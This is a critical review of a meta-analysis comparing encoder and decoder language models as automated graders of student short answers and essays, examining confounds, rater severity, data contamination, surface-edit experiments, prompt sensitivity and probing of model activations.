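Hardy's regression adjusts for training approach, which should help but can't fully solve the problem. The four approaches in the table of studies are ordinary fine-tuning, a lighter kind of fine-tuning combined with a prompt, single prompts and multiple prompts. Judging by the counts, all the encoders fall under ordinary fine-tuning and all the decoders under the other three. No approach includes both types of model, so how much of the difference the regression attributes to model type rather than training approach depends on its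 assumptions about how much training approaches usually vary. This may be why the decoder estimate changes so much between versions.

The adjustment for study has a similar weakness. Only one of the eight studies, by Kim and colleagues, tested both encoders and decoders, so most of the comparison is between research teams that also differed in their prompts, software and care.

In 2022, Ormerod fine-tuned a range of encoders, and their median QWK was 0.76. An ensemble of them produced what Hardy still considered the best result on the dataset in 2026. In 2024, Ormerod and Kwako tested decoders small enough to run on modest hardware, and the median was 0.61. But half of the 2024 results came from prompting and half from fine-tuning, and the quartiles were far apart, at 0.34 and 0.75. If most of the higher scores came from the fine-tuned models, as they probably did, those models came close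 to Ormerod's encoders. The ensemble of fine-tuned decoders still scored below the encoder ensemble, which is better evidence for Hardy than the difference between the medians.

One study, by Sivakumar and colleagues, also has a very large influence. It supplied 360 of the 890 results, and 63% of those for decoders, by prompting six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Its median QWK was 0.45, the lowest of the eight studies. Hardy found that its results on question 3 looked like random scoring, probably because someone had matched answers with the wrong scores, and reports dropping that question. But the final table still has 60 results for each of the six models, which divides evenly among ten questions but not nine, so question 3 may still be included.

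Hardy repeated the analysis without this study and one other that had errors, which left 490 results. In eight of the nine versions, the interval for the decoder penalty included zero. The benefit of model size also disappeared, with estimates of 0.00 or −0.01. The penalty for reading questions barely changed, staying between −0.20 and −0.24.

### Why reading questions are harder

The reading penalty is the most stable finding in the meta-analysis. It lowers a grader with a QWK of 0.78 to about 0.68. Hardy takes it as a sign that models perform poorly when scoring depends on meaning instead of keywords. If next-token training caused the penalty, decoders should lose more than encoders on reading questions. Hardy tested for this in the smaller dataset and found no difference (estimate 0.01, interval −0.04 to 0.05).

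Programs that had no next-token training also do worse on reading. In their work on German answers, Sun and colleagues ran a side experiment on ASAP-SAS and listed earlier systems' QWK for each question. The table averages these figures over the five science and five reading questions:

| System | Science | Reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered features, 2015 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
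| Neural networks trained on scored answers, 2017 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Engineered features, 2019 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, the best encoder, 2026 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3B, the best decoder, 2026 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

The 2015 system, which relied on word overlap, a dictionary of related words and reference answers, has the largest difference. RoBERTa has the smallest, as Hardy might expect, but BERT, tested in the same experiment, has a difference of 0.09, equal to Llama's.

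The reading questions are harder for every kind of program here, so next-token training can't be the general cause. These questions may allow a wider range of correct answers, or depend more on a passage that many graders never see. With only five questions of each kind, one or two unusual ones could also account for much of the average difference.

### Why the design cannot isolate the objective

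To show that next-token training lowers scoring accuracy, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in training objective. The encoders and decoders in these studies also differ in attention pattern, size, training data, tokeniser and fine-tuning, and most of the decoders had been through post-training. Even the controlled pairs of encoders and decoders that Weller and colleagues built don't fully separate the objective from the attention pattern, and the models in the meta-analysis are much less closely matched.

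The outcome measure is also a problem. Hardy theorizes that decoders give too much weight to surface form, but the data contain no measure of spelling, polish or likelihood, only QWK, which can be low for many reasons.

One such reason is severity. Suppose a program scores the twenty condensation answers from the first section, to which the teacher gave five 0s, ten 1s and five 2s. The program never ranks a worse answer above a better one, but it scores every answer one point lower than the teacher did, except those already at 0. Its QWK would be only 0.40, even though its scores depended entirely on the science in the answers.

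Prompted models often have this problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. Eleven of the models also scored essays from ASAP, a related public dataset of longer writing by American students. All eleven gave lower scores than the human raters on all four essay questions, sometimes by more than 30% of the scale, while two trained people differed from each other by about 1%.

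A fine-tuned grader learns from human scores how severe the raters were, but a prompted grader is not trained on those scores. Differences in calibration could therefore explain some of the gap between encoders and decoders, but probably not all of it. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each model's average severity, the typical error on the Brazilian essays fell only from 191 points to 160.

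Hardy does not entirely rule out such explanations. The abstract says that the decoders' results might come from "poor implementation by thoughtful researchers", and the discussion acknowledges that choices about data, prompting and fine-tuning can matter more than architecture. The regression is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that autoregressive training steers models away from construct validity.

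### Newer results on the same questions

The newest model in the meta-analysis is GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Unlike o1, none of the models was trained to reason at length before answering. Several experiments from 2026 provide more evidence, though mostly from small models.

The side experiment by Sun and colleagues is the most useful, because they fine-tuned encoders and decoders in the same way and trained one model to score all ten questions. The best decoder, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, had an average QWK of 0.791, and the best encoder, RoBERTa, had 0.755. On the question about Rose, RoBERTa scored 0.703 and the decoder scored 0.748, slightly above the 0.734 that Hardy gives as the best result.

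This is the opposite of what Hardy's coefficient predicts. Applying the 0.39 penalty to RoBERTa's score would give a decoder of Llama's size a QWK of about 0.59, even after allowing for its extra parameters. Llama had over twenty times as many parameters as RoBERTa, so the experiment doesn't show that decoders are better at equal size. But a school choosing between the two would have no reason to expect the decoder to score worse.

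The experiment does support Hardy's complaint that progress has been slow. The 2019 system with engineered features also averaged 0.791, although it used a separate model for each question.

How researchers get a score out of a decoder can matter as much as which type of model they choose. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same decoders in two ways. One version generated the score as text. The other had a scoring head, a small added layer that turns the model's internal representations into a number for each level of the rubric, and the level with the highest number became the score. The table gives their macro-F1 on ASAP-SAS, with the best of four designs for the scoring head:

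| Model | Generates the score | Scoring head |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 56.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 73.6 | 80.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 74.6 | 79.4 |

Both versions of each model had the same next-token pretraining, so pretraining can't explain the difference between them, which is almost 22 points for the smallest model. On other datasets, the researchers found that the versions that generated a score did especially badly on the higher score levels, which they attribute to the rubric listing the highest level last. Whatever the cause, a decoder that generates inaccurate scores may still have what it needs to score accurately.

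Prompting remains less reliable. In *S-GRADES*, Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026) prompted GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 14 scoring datasets. On the short-answer datasets with numerical scores, the models' average QWK was between 0.34 and 0.43. ASAP-SAS was among the datasets they handled most consistently. These are inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

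### Whether models had already seen the answers

ASAP-SAS has been public since 2012, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, a problem called contamination. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes training data that contains only the test inputs from training data that also contains the correct labels. In short-answer scoring, the inputs are the students' answers and the labels are the human scores. A model that had seen only the answers might assign a higher probability to their odd spellings, while one that had also seen the scores could reproduce those scores without evaluating the answers.

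The best available check for memorisation used the ASAP essays, not the short answers. Sunkavalli gave models the first 150 words of an essay and measured how closely their continuations matched the rest of it. As a control, Sunkavalli ran the same test on newly generated essays that no model could have seen. None of the 22 combinations of model and dataset showed signs of memorisation. Sunkavalli calls such tests weak detectors, since a model may have learned from a text without being able to recite it. The test also wouldn't work on ASAP-SAS, where most answers are far shorter than 150 words.

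A very high score on a public dataset isn't proof of contamination either. Seuti and Ray Choudhury report a QWK of up to 0.96 for GPT-4o-mini on the ASAP essays, while the best models in Sunkavalli's tests reached correlations of only 0.51 to 0.69 with a human rater. Memorised scores could produce this gap, but so could the way the QWK was calculated. The eight essay questions have different scales, from 0–3 up to 0–60. If the QWK of 0.96 was calculated across all of them together, a grader could get a very high QWK just by keeping its scores within each question's scale.

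Contamination would probably reduce the decoder penalty rather than cause it. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, while most of the decoders were trained on large collections of web text gathered years after the competition. If the decoders saw the answers and scores in training, their QWK should be higher than it would be on new questions, and the true penalty would be larger than Hardy's data suggest. Possible exposure also weakens the evidence from 2026, since it could explain part of Llama's lead over RoBERTa. Repeating the comparison on unpublished answers would remove this uncertainty.

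## How grades change when only the surface changes

Hardy's data contain only agreement scores, which can't show whether a grader responded to the spelling or the science. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing an answer's scores before and after editing it.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) sorts edits to a text by their expected effect on a model's output. Changing random characters or swapping in a synonym should leave the output the same, while adding a negation or exchanging "before" and "after" should change it. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable and Oversensitive* names two ways a scorer can fail. It is oversensitive when a small change to the text changes the score a lot, and overstable when a large change to the text changes the score only a little.

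The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, though. In the misspelled condensation answer, correcting the spelling alters six words and should leave the score at 2. Changing "the glas is cold" to "the glas is warm" alters only one word but ruins the explanation, so it should cost a point. The table compares the correct scores with those of an imaginary grader that follows polish:

| Version of the answer | Correct score | Grader that follows polish |
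|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 |
| Spelling corrected | 2 | 2 |
| "Cold" changed to "warm" | 1 | 1 |
| Both changes | 1 | 2 |

This grader is right half the time and never off by more than a point, so its agreement with a teacher might look respectable. But its score rises when an edit improves the spelling and stays the same when an edit makes the explanation wrong.

A fair test needs edits that change an answer's content as well as edits that change only its surface, because a grader that gave every answer a score of 1 would pass any test of surface changes alone. A prompted model's scores can also vary from one day to the next, so researchers need to measure how much they change when the answers haven't been edited.

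### How a tokenizer splits a misspelling

Spelling can affect a model's input before the model processes any meaning. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each token with a number, and the model receives only the numbers. "Likwid" might become "lik", "w" and "id", whose three numbers have no built-in connection with the one for "liquid". The model must have learned the connection from other text or infer it from the context. "Vaper" is a different problem because it is a real word for someone who uses e-cigarettes. The words before it, "in the air as", make water vapour the likelier meaning.

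In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, the ones that keep whole words together tended to be more vulnerable to typos such as "doctro" for "doctor", because one wrong letter can break a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces throughout divided the text more consistently, which fits poorly with Hardy's suggestion that small vocabularies handle children's spelling badly.

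Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokenizer, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. They also measured how far such noise shifted decoders' predictions of the next token, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.69. Corrupting a tenth of the characters shifted the predictions by 0.30, and deleting a tenth of the words shifted them by 0.17. Further training on noisy text reduced the shift from corrupted characters to 0.17.

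An edit's effect depends on its type as well as the number of tokens it alters. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that disturbed equal numbers of tokens, deleting a word changed a model's representation of the sentence about three times as much as misspelling one. This is reassuring, since a missing word usually changes the meaning more than a misspelled one.

None of this gives a school a reason to prefer encoders. Tao and colleagues found that decoders handled character errors better than the embedding models they tested, most of which were encoders. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) reports that larger models also handle typing errors better than smaller ones, but are still affected by them. *perturber* (2026), which describes software for making such edits, lists twelve cases in which changing a science question without changing its meaning turned a model's right answer into a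 wrong one. These cases were selected as examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Broken tokens might make a model misread an answer, but that alone would not produce a consistent penalty for bad spelling.

### Editing 545 student answers

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, edited real student answers in a wide range of ways. The answers came from a situational judgment test, which asks students to explain how they would handle a difficult situation. In one scenario, two friends, Kendra and Alex, lead a group project and disagree about Kendra's strict schedule. Students explain how the pair could have planned the project better with their group. The test measures skills such as collaboration and critical thinking, so spelling, grammar and organisation are irrelevant to the score.

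In the scoring system, GPT-5-series models check an answer for particular features, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a regression combines these features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan built the system with 26,571 human-scored answers. For the experiments, they chose 545 answers by 318 students, covering all 30 questions and the full range of scores, and rescored each one after every edit.

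The table gives the average score after each of the main edits. Cohen's *d* is the change in the average divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Edit | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a summary of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
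| Add a stock phrase | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Corrupt 10% of characters | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| Corrupt 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Corrupt 40% of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Rewrite at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewrite at a first-year university level | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Pair with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Pair with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

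Padding did not raise the grades. Adding a summary of the scenario made the answers 77% longer but left the average grade almost unchanged, and repeating the whole answer lowered it. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with Ravindran and Choi's test of an earlier transformer-based essay scorer, in which repeating the text raised marks by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. A scorer fitted to human marks could learn to reward length because longer essays tend to get higher marks. Kabra, Li and colleagues (2020) had found that altering as much as a quarter of an essay with unrelated material did not lower its score from the essay scorers of their time, and on average such material raised it.

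The stock phrase was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." It has some relevance, since respect is part of working well with others, but a student could memorise it and add it to almost any answer. The scores also became less spread out, as they would if weak answers gained the most.

The spelling errors were much worse than a child's. Software replaced, deleted or inserted characters at random. At a rate of 30%, it turned a sentence about the system's robustness into "These esflts indicape that ofur ecsrind sytv ails rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs." Scores barely fell at 30% but dropped sharply at 40%, where a human marker would also struggle to find any evidence of the skill.

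For the reading-level test, GPT-5 mini rewrote every answer in simpler or more complex language while keeping its meaning. Simplifying one answer about Kendra and Alex removed words like "acknowledging" and "efficiency" and took it from an eleventh-grade reading level to a second-grade one, but its score stayed at 4.6. Across all the answers, the average score rose almost steadily with reading level. The simplest and most complex versions differed by 0.33 points, slightly more than the number of points lost by repeating the whole answer. The simplest versions were about 12 words shorter than the originals, so they may have lost some content. But the most complex versions were also about five words shorter than the originals, and they scored higher.

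These rewrites also provide some indirect evidence against a strong likelihood bias. Text by one GPT-5 model is probably more predictable to another than a student's writing, so a strong bias should generally have raised the rewrites' scores. But at five of the six reading levels tested, the rewrites scored slightly lower than the originals.

Scores fell sharply when the answer no longer fitted the question. The system gave the lowest possible score to 35% of answers paired with a question about a different skill, compared with 3.7% of the originals. Answers paired with another question about the same skill still averaged 2.38, so general talk about collaboration earned some credit even when it was unrelated to the situation. But swapping whole answers is a crude way to change content, and it doesn't test whether the system would detect one bad piece of advice in an otherwise sensible answer.

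Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, and they evaluated a system they had built. Their results are also averages, which could hide unfair changes to individual scores. If spelling errors had raised half the scores by half a point and lowered the other half by the same amount, *d* would be zero.

The results may not extend to a model that gives a score directly. In this system, the models had to find specified features, and a regression fitted to human scores set the weight of each feature. Walsh and Ivan warn that systems with less capable models may handle spelling errors less well.

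### Informal and imprecise language

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* found much larger effects when models gave the scores themselves. The researchers wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer, keeping its content the same. An informal algebra answer, for example, began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored every version from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling or style. Essay scores fell all the same:

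| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |

Broken tokens are an unlikely explanation, because the version with spelling errors lost the least. The researchers suggest that models learn to associate informal language with poor work, since much of the informal text they train on comes from social media and casual forums. That would be a preference for formal language, which fits Hardy's second step better than difficulty with misspelled words does. But no independent graders checked whether the informal essays were as persuasive as the formal ones.

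In mathematics and programming, the edits made little difference to the grades, and the researchers concluded that models grade objective subjects fairly. The mathematics results only weakly support this conclusion, because both models gave most of the mathematics answers nearly full marks and their scores had almost no correlation with the researchers' own. The experiment included no deliberately wrong answers, so a grader that gave every answer 10 would also have appeared unbiased.

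Some evidence suggests that automated graders mark down real science answers for weak language. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 explanations by ninth-grade students in Hamburg. The students had to explain why an astronaut in space can't hear a colleague shouting but can hear him faintly when their helmets touch. An expert had scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for understanding and, separately, from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling.

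Feser and Tschisgale compared an expert's scores for understanding with those of eleven automated scorers. Two were prompted models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, and nine combined an embedding with a statistical classifier. All eleven were more likely to underestimate a student's understanding when the language was weaker. Each point lost on language multiplied the odds of an underestimate by between 1.3 and 3.9, although the relationship was statistically significant for only five scorers. Most scorers did not overrate well-written explanations, so a scorer can penalize weak language without also rewarding polish.

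Because nobody edited these explanations, the cause is uncertain. A student who writes imprecisely may also have explained slightly less, and a three-point scale for understanding would miss small differences. Feser and Tschisgale point out that imprecise wording can also hide evidence of understanding, and they call for experiments that vary the language while keeping the understanding constant. The same pattern appeared in scorers that used models related to BERT, which aren't trained to predict the next token, so next-token training can't be its only cause.

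### When the rubric scores language

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, compared how encoders and decoders grade essays by learners of English. They fine-tuned BERT and two similar models on human-scored essays, and prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 to score the same kind of essay. They then edited the essays in eight ways, such as correcting errors, misspelling words and shuffling sentences. The rubrics reward correct language, a wide vocabulary and clear organisation, so each of these surface edits should move the score in a known direction.

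The table shows QWK before any edits and the average change in score, on a scale from 1 to 5, for essays from the TOEFL exam:

| | BERT, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5, prompted | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK with human scores | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.64 | +0.92 |
| Misspell about 15% of words | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
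| Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.01 | −0.42 | −0.29 |

BERT agreed with human scores far better than the GPT models did, yet its scores hardly changed when an essay's sentences were shuffled. The other encoders' scores changed only slightly more, except that RoBERTa's fell by 0.19 points when sentences were shuffled within paragraphs. Shuffling destroys most of an essay's argument, so BERT was apparently predicting human scores from the quality of individual sentences. That works for ordinary essays, whose sentences are already in order.

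Hardy expects encoders to be better at combining evidence from different parts of a text, but these results suggest the opposite. Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 50 to 800 essays from a second dataset, and four of the five versions still lowered their scores after a shuffle. But GPT-3.5 is also far larger than BERT, so the comparison doesn't isolate reading direction or training objective. The models are also old, so GPT-4's low agreement is weak evidence about current graders.

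Wang and colleagues tested only the direction of each change, and the rubrics don't specify how many points to deduct for a given number of misspellings. They also didn't vary the content, arguing that researchers can change language without changing content but can't change content without changing language. This is strictly true, but changing "cold" to "warm" barely alters the language of the condensation answer.

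### Changing the meaning with one word

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade answers to school science questions, then used software to add typing errors, replace words with synonyms and paraphrase whole answers. These edits accidentally changed the meaning of some answers. Synonyms reduced the model's accuracy the most, typing errors reduced it somewhat, and paraphrasing made almost no difference.

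However, when the researchers examined two of the rejected answers, they found that the model could mark an answer incorrect because the replacement word had changed its meaning or broken its grammar. The experiment counted these rejections as mistakes because the human label belonged to the original answer, but a careful teacher might also have rejected an answer whose meaning had changed. Part of the model's apparent weakness may therefore have been a proper response to changed content.

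Deng and colleagues also replaced answers with text that had no content, such as "I don't know" or the single word "solution". The model rejected more than 90% of these and similar attempts to trick it. In some of the remaining cases, it took the explanation from the reference answer in its prompt and credited the student with it. Mao and colleagues similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro gave partial credit in mathematics for reasoning that wasn't in the answer.

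Negation would be a harder test, because adding "not" can reverse a claim while leaving every other word in place. Current models still have trouble with negation outside grading. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then on the same questions with a negation added. When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer 37% to 71% of the time, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

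Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models they examined process negation. The word "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens an alternative, such as "Paris", but the model still gives the original answer if that answer has strong enough support. A grader might make a similar mistake with "the water did not come from the air", since "water", "come from" and "air" all match the rubric and only "not" counts against them.

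But grading differs from this task in ways that might make it easier. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a slip. A grader also only has to compare the student's claim with the rubric, not produce an alternative answer. Walsh and Ivan, Wang and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues did not test negation in student answers, so the results from Yoon's questions give reason for concern but don't measure how often graders make this mistake.

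### Changing the prompt

Scores can also change when only the grading instructions change. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities using 27 prompts. The prompts varied in how much of the rubric they included, what information they gave about the usual distribution of marks, and whether the model was to give a mark directly or first work through the criteria or grade bands.

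The part of the prompt that mattered most depended on the model. The amount of rubric detail accounted for 57% of the variation in Gemini's accuracy across prompts but had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude. For GPT-5.4, the scoring method mattered most, accounting for 35% of the variation. For Claude, the scoring method accounted for 32% and the information about marks for 24%.

At one university, the typical error was 5.8 marks out of 100 with the best combination of model and prompt and 10.9 with the worst. The worst combination was less accurate than giving every essay the average mark, which would have produced an error of 7.0. The best combination used Gemini and the worst used Claude, so the gap reflects the choice of model as well as the prompt. Corsi and colleagues also picked the best and worst after seeing the results, which exaggerates the difference. For individual essays,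 the prompt explained no more than 2% of the variation in any model's marks. But if a prompt makes a model slightly too harsh on every essay, the small errors can add up to a large one across a whole class.

The same change to a rubric can increase one model's agreement with human graders and reduce another's. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added examples and background information to rubrics for scoring each quality of an essay separately. For word choice in one set of argumentative essays, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.45 to 0.55 for GPT-4o but fell from 0.55 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 70B.

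Many of these changes gave the models new information as well as new wording, so they aren't pure tests of surface form. But they do mean that a bias measured with one model and prompt may be larger or smaller with another. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* concludes that telling a model to ignore style isn't enough to prevent a penalty. However, every prompt in the experiment contained that instruction, so the results can't show whether it reduced the penalty.

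## Which features language-model graders weight and represent

An editing experiment tests only the features that researchers choose to edit. To find out which features matter in ordinary marking, researchers can collect a grader's scores for many unedited essays, measure a range of features in each essay, and find which ones best predict the scores. They can then repeat the analysis with human scores to compare how much weight the model and people give each feature.

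*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, a conference paper from April 2026, compares human scores with those from Qwen, a language model from Alibaba, on 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. It covers 16 features. Qwen's overall scores were highly consistent with the human ones, but grammatical accuracy, sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences had more weight in Qwen's scores, especially in high-scoring essays. Complex vocabulary could also make up for mistakes in grammar and spelling in Qwen's scores. The human raters tolerated minor errors and put more emphasis on content and visual presentation.

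Hardy would expect this pattern. But an essay by someone learning English is partly a test of English, so grammar and vocabulary are relevant to the score, unlike in the condensation question. At most, Qwen gave them too much weight. The human raters' attention to visual presentation is harder to defend, unless the rubric gave marks for neatness.

Feature weights are also only correlations. Students with more developed ideas may need more complex sentences to express them, so a grader that responded only to ideas could appear to reward syntax. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes earlier analyses of this kind, including *Opening the blackbox of LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), as observational, and argues that researchers have to intervene inside the model to find out whether a feature affects the score.

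### Asking a model to write the rubric

A simpler way to learn which features a model grades on is to prompt it for its grading rules. Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, had a model write its own rubrics for 12 middle-school science questions, mostly on physics. For each question, experts had already written an analytic rubric, which is a list of separate rules for judging an answer. One question is about sweets with a red coating dropped into cold, room-temperature and hot water. The main rule in the experts' rubric for this question is that water and dye molecules move faster when the water is hotter.

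The model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Another program compared the meaning of each of Mixtral's rules with the experts' rules. The resulting F1 score combines the share of Mixtral's rules that matched an expert rule with the share of expert rules that Mixtral found, and 1 is a perfect match. Mixtral then used each rubric to grade 100 student answers per question:

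| Rubric used for grading | F1 against expert rubric | Grading accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No analytic rubric | – | 34.8% |
| Experts' rubric | 1.00 | 50.4% |
| Mixtral's, after one example rubric | 0.58 | 49.2% |
| Mixtral's, after eleven example rubrics | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| The same, plus a description of each score level | 0.75 | 54.6% |
| The same eleven, plus graded student answers | 0.35 | 48.4% |

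Showing Mixtral graded answers made its rubrics much worse. Most of the faulty rules it then wrote were what Wu and colleagues call shortcuts, which name a topic without specifying what the student has to get right about it. For a question about how heating affects water molecules, one rule required only that the answer show the molecules' kinetic energy before and after heating. A student who wrote that kinetic energy falls as water warms would satisfy it.

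These rules would cause construct underrepresentation, because a grader following them would check for the term "kinetic energy" but not for the explanation. The rules reward word choice, which is part of surface form, but not fluency or polish. Pretraining can't be the whole cause, because Mixtral wrote sound rules for the same question when its prompt contained example rubrics but no graded answers.

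The faulty rubrics lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. Wu and colleagues suggest that students who use the right keywords have usually explained the idea correctly too. If so, grading by keywords works until students learn to exploit it. The correlation would also explain how graded examples can raise a model's agreement with human scores, as they did for GPT-4o on the Israeli biology questions, without teaching it what the question is about.

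Alternatively, Mixtral may not have followed any of the rubrics closely. The test answers were spread evenly over two or three score levels, so guessing would have been right between a third and half of the time. Even the best rubric brought accuracy to only 54.6%. A rubric that a model writes on request may have little to do with how it grades.

Some of the mismatches were also debatable. Mixtral generated a rule that air molecules in a ball move more slowly at low temperatures, while the experts had written that they move faster at high ones. The comparison program counted Mixtral's rule as wrong. Wu and colleagues agree that the two statements are scientifically equivalent but note that a student who knows one may not know the other.

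### How probing works

Researchers can also look for information about quality in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token in each layer. The usual method is called probing:

1. Run a set of human-scored essays through the model without changing its weights.
2. Record the activations in one layer at the end of the grading prompt, where they can reflect the whole essay.
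3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the human score from those activations.
4. Test the formula on essays that were not used to fit it.

For a linear probe, the formula is

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives each one a weight, $b$ is a constant and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted score. If the predictions are good, the activations contain information related to the score in a form that is easy to extract.

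*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing a model's activations to decoding brain scans. The smallest unit of a typical scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can read every artificial neuron exactly. Probes can separate true statements from false ones using activations from a model's early and middle layers, but the information is often lost or harder to extract in later layers. A model may therefore give a wrong answer, or possibly a wrong grade, even though a probe can find the right one in its activations.

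*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used probes to judge whether sentences were grammatical, then compared the probes' scores with the length-adjusted probability the model gave each sentence. Across six models and three sets of sentences, the correlations were only 0.07 to 0.40. The models' activations therefore contain information about grammar that their likelihoods don't capture, so a grader that rewards good grammar, as Qwen did, isn't necessarily rewarding probable text.

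### Finding essay quality in the activations

Probes can predict human essay scores quite well. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate probe to each attention head, one of the components in a layer that pass information between tokens. They used the ASAP essays and tested each probe on a question left out of its training. The probe on the best head in Qwen3-8B averaged a QWK of 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier system designed to score essays on new questions.

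Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the probes, because the team chose the best head by its results on the test essays. Another of their models, Llama 2 7B, has 1,024 heads, and among that many, one is likely to do well partly by luck.

The probes' accuracy on different traits matters more for Hardy's argument. The best probes on Qwen3-8B reached a QWK of 0.688 for how well an essay kept to the question and 0.649 for content, but only 0.542 for conventions such as spelling and punctuation. A model that had learned mainly about surface form should show the opposite pattern. But essays that are good in one respect are often good in others, so a probe trained on content scores may pick up general quality. Qwen3-8B has also been through post-training, which could have added some of this information.

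In *From Texts to Scores*, Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) traced how information about essay quality develops as a model processes an essay. They probed eight models on two sets of English essays and one of Portuguese essays. The information emerged gradually from layer to layer and changed little when they reworded the grading prompt. Probes trained on one essay question worked to some extent on others, even when the rubrics differed. More complex probes were only slightly and inconsistently better than linear ones. They also found individual neurons whose activity strongly correlated with essay scores. In longer essays, more of these neurons were in the deeper layers.

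### What base models contain

Huang and colleagues probed 25 base models with 0.13 billion to 10.3 billion parameters. Most graders in use have been through post-training, so a preference for polish could have come from either pretraining or post-training. Base models have only been pretrained, so any information about essay quality in their activations must come from pretraining. This makes them the closest available test of Hardy's claim about pretraining. But they don't isolate the effect of the next-token objective, because what a model learns also depends on its training text, and the experiment included no models trained on masked words for comparison.

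The essays came from BESTEP, an English test for university students in Taiwan. The table shows how well probes predicted the overall human score on each of the test's three writing tasks. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every response the average score. The peak is the $R^2$ in each model's best layer. The last column counts the models whose peak was higher than chance would explain, after a correction for choosing the best layer.

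| Task | Responses | Average length | Mean peak $R^2$ | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 words | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails giving an opinion | 24 | 117 words | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| Essays | 30 | 214 words | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

Pretraining alone therefore gives a model considerable information related to essay quality. The evidence is weakest for short answers, which are closest in length to those in ASAP-SAS. But the short-answer task also had the fewest responses and a coarser scoring scale, which make a good probe harder to fit.

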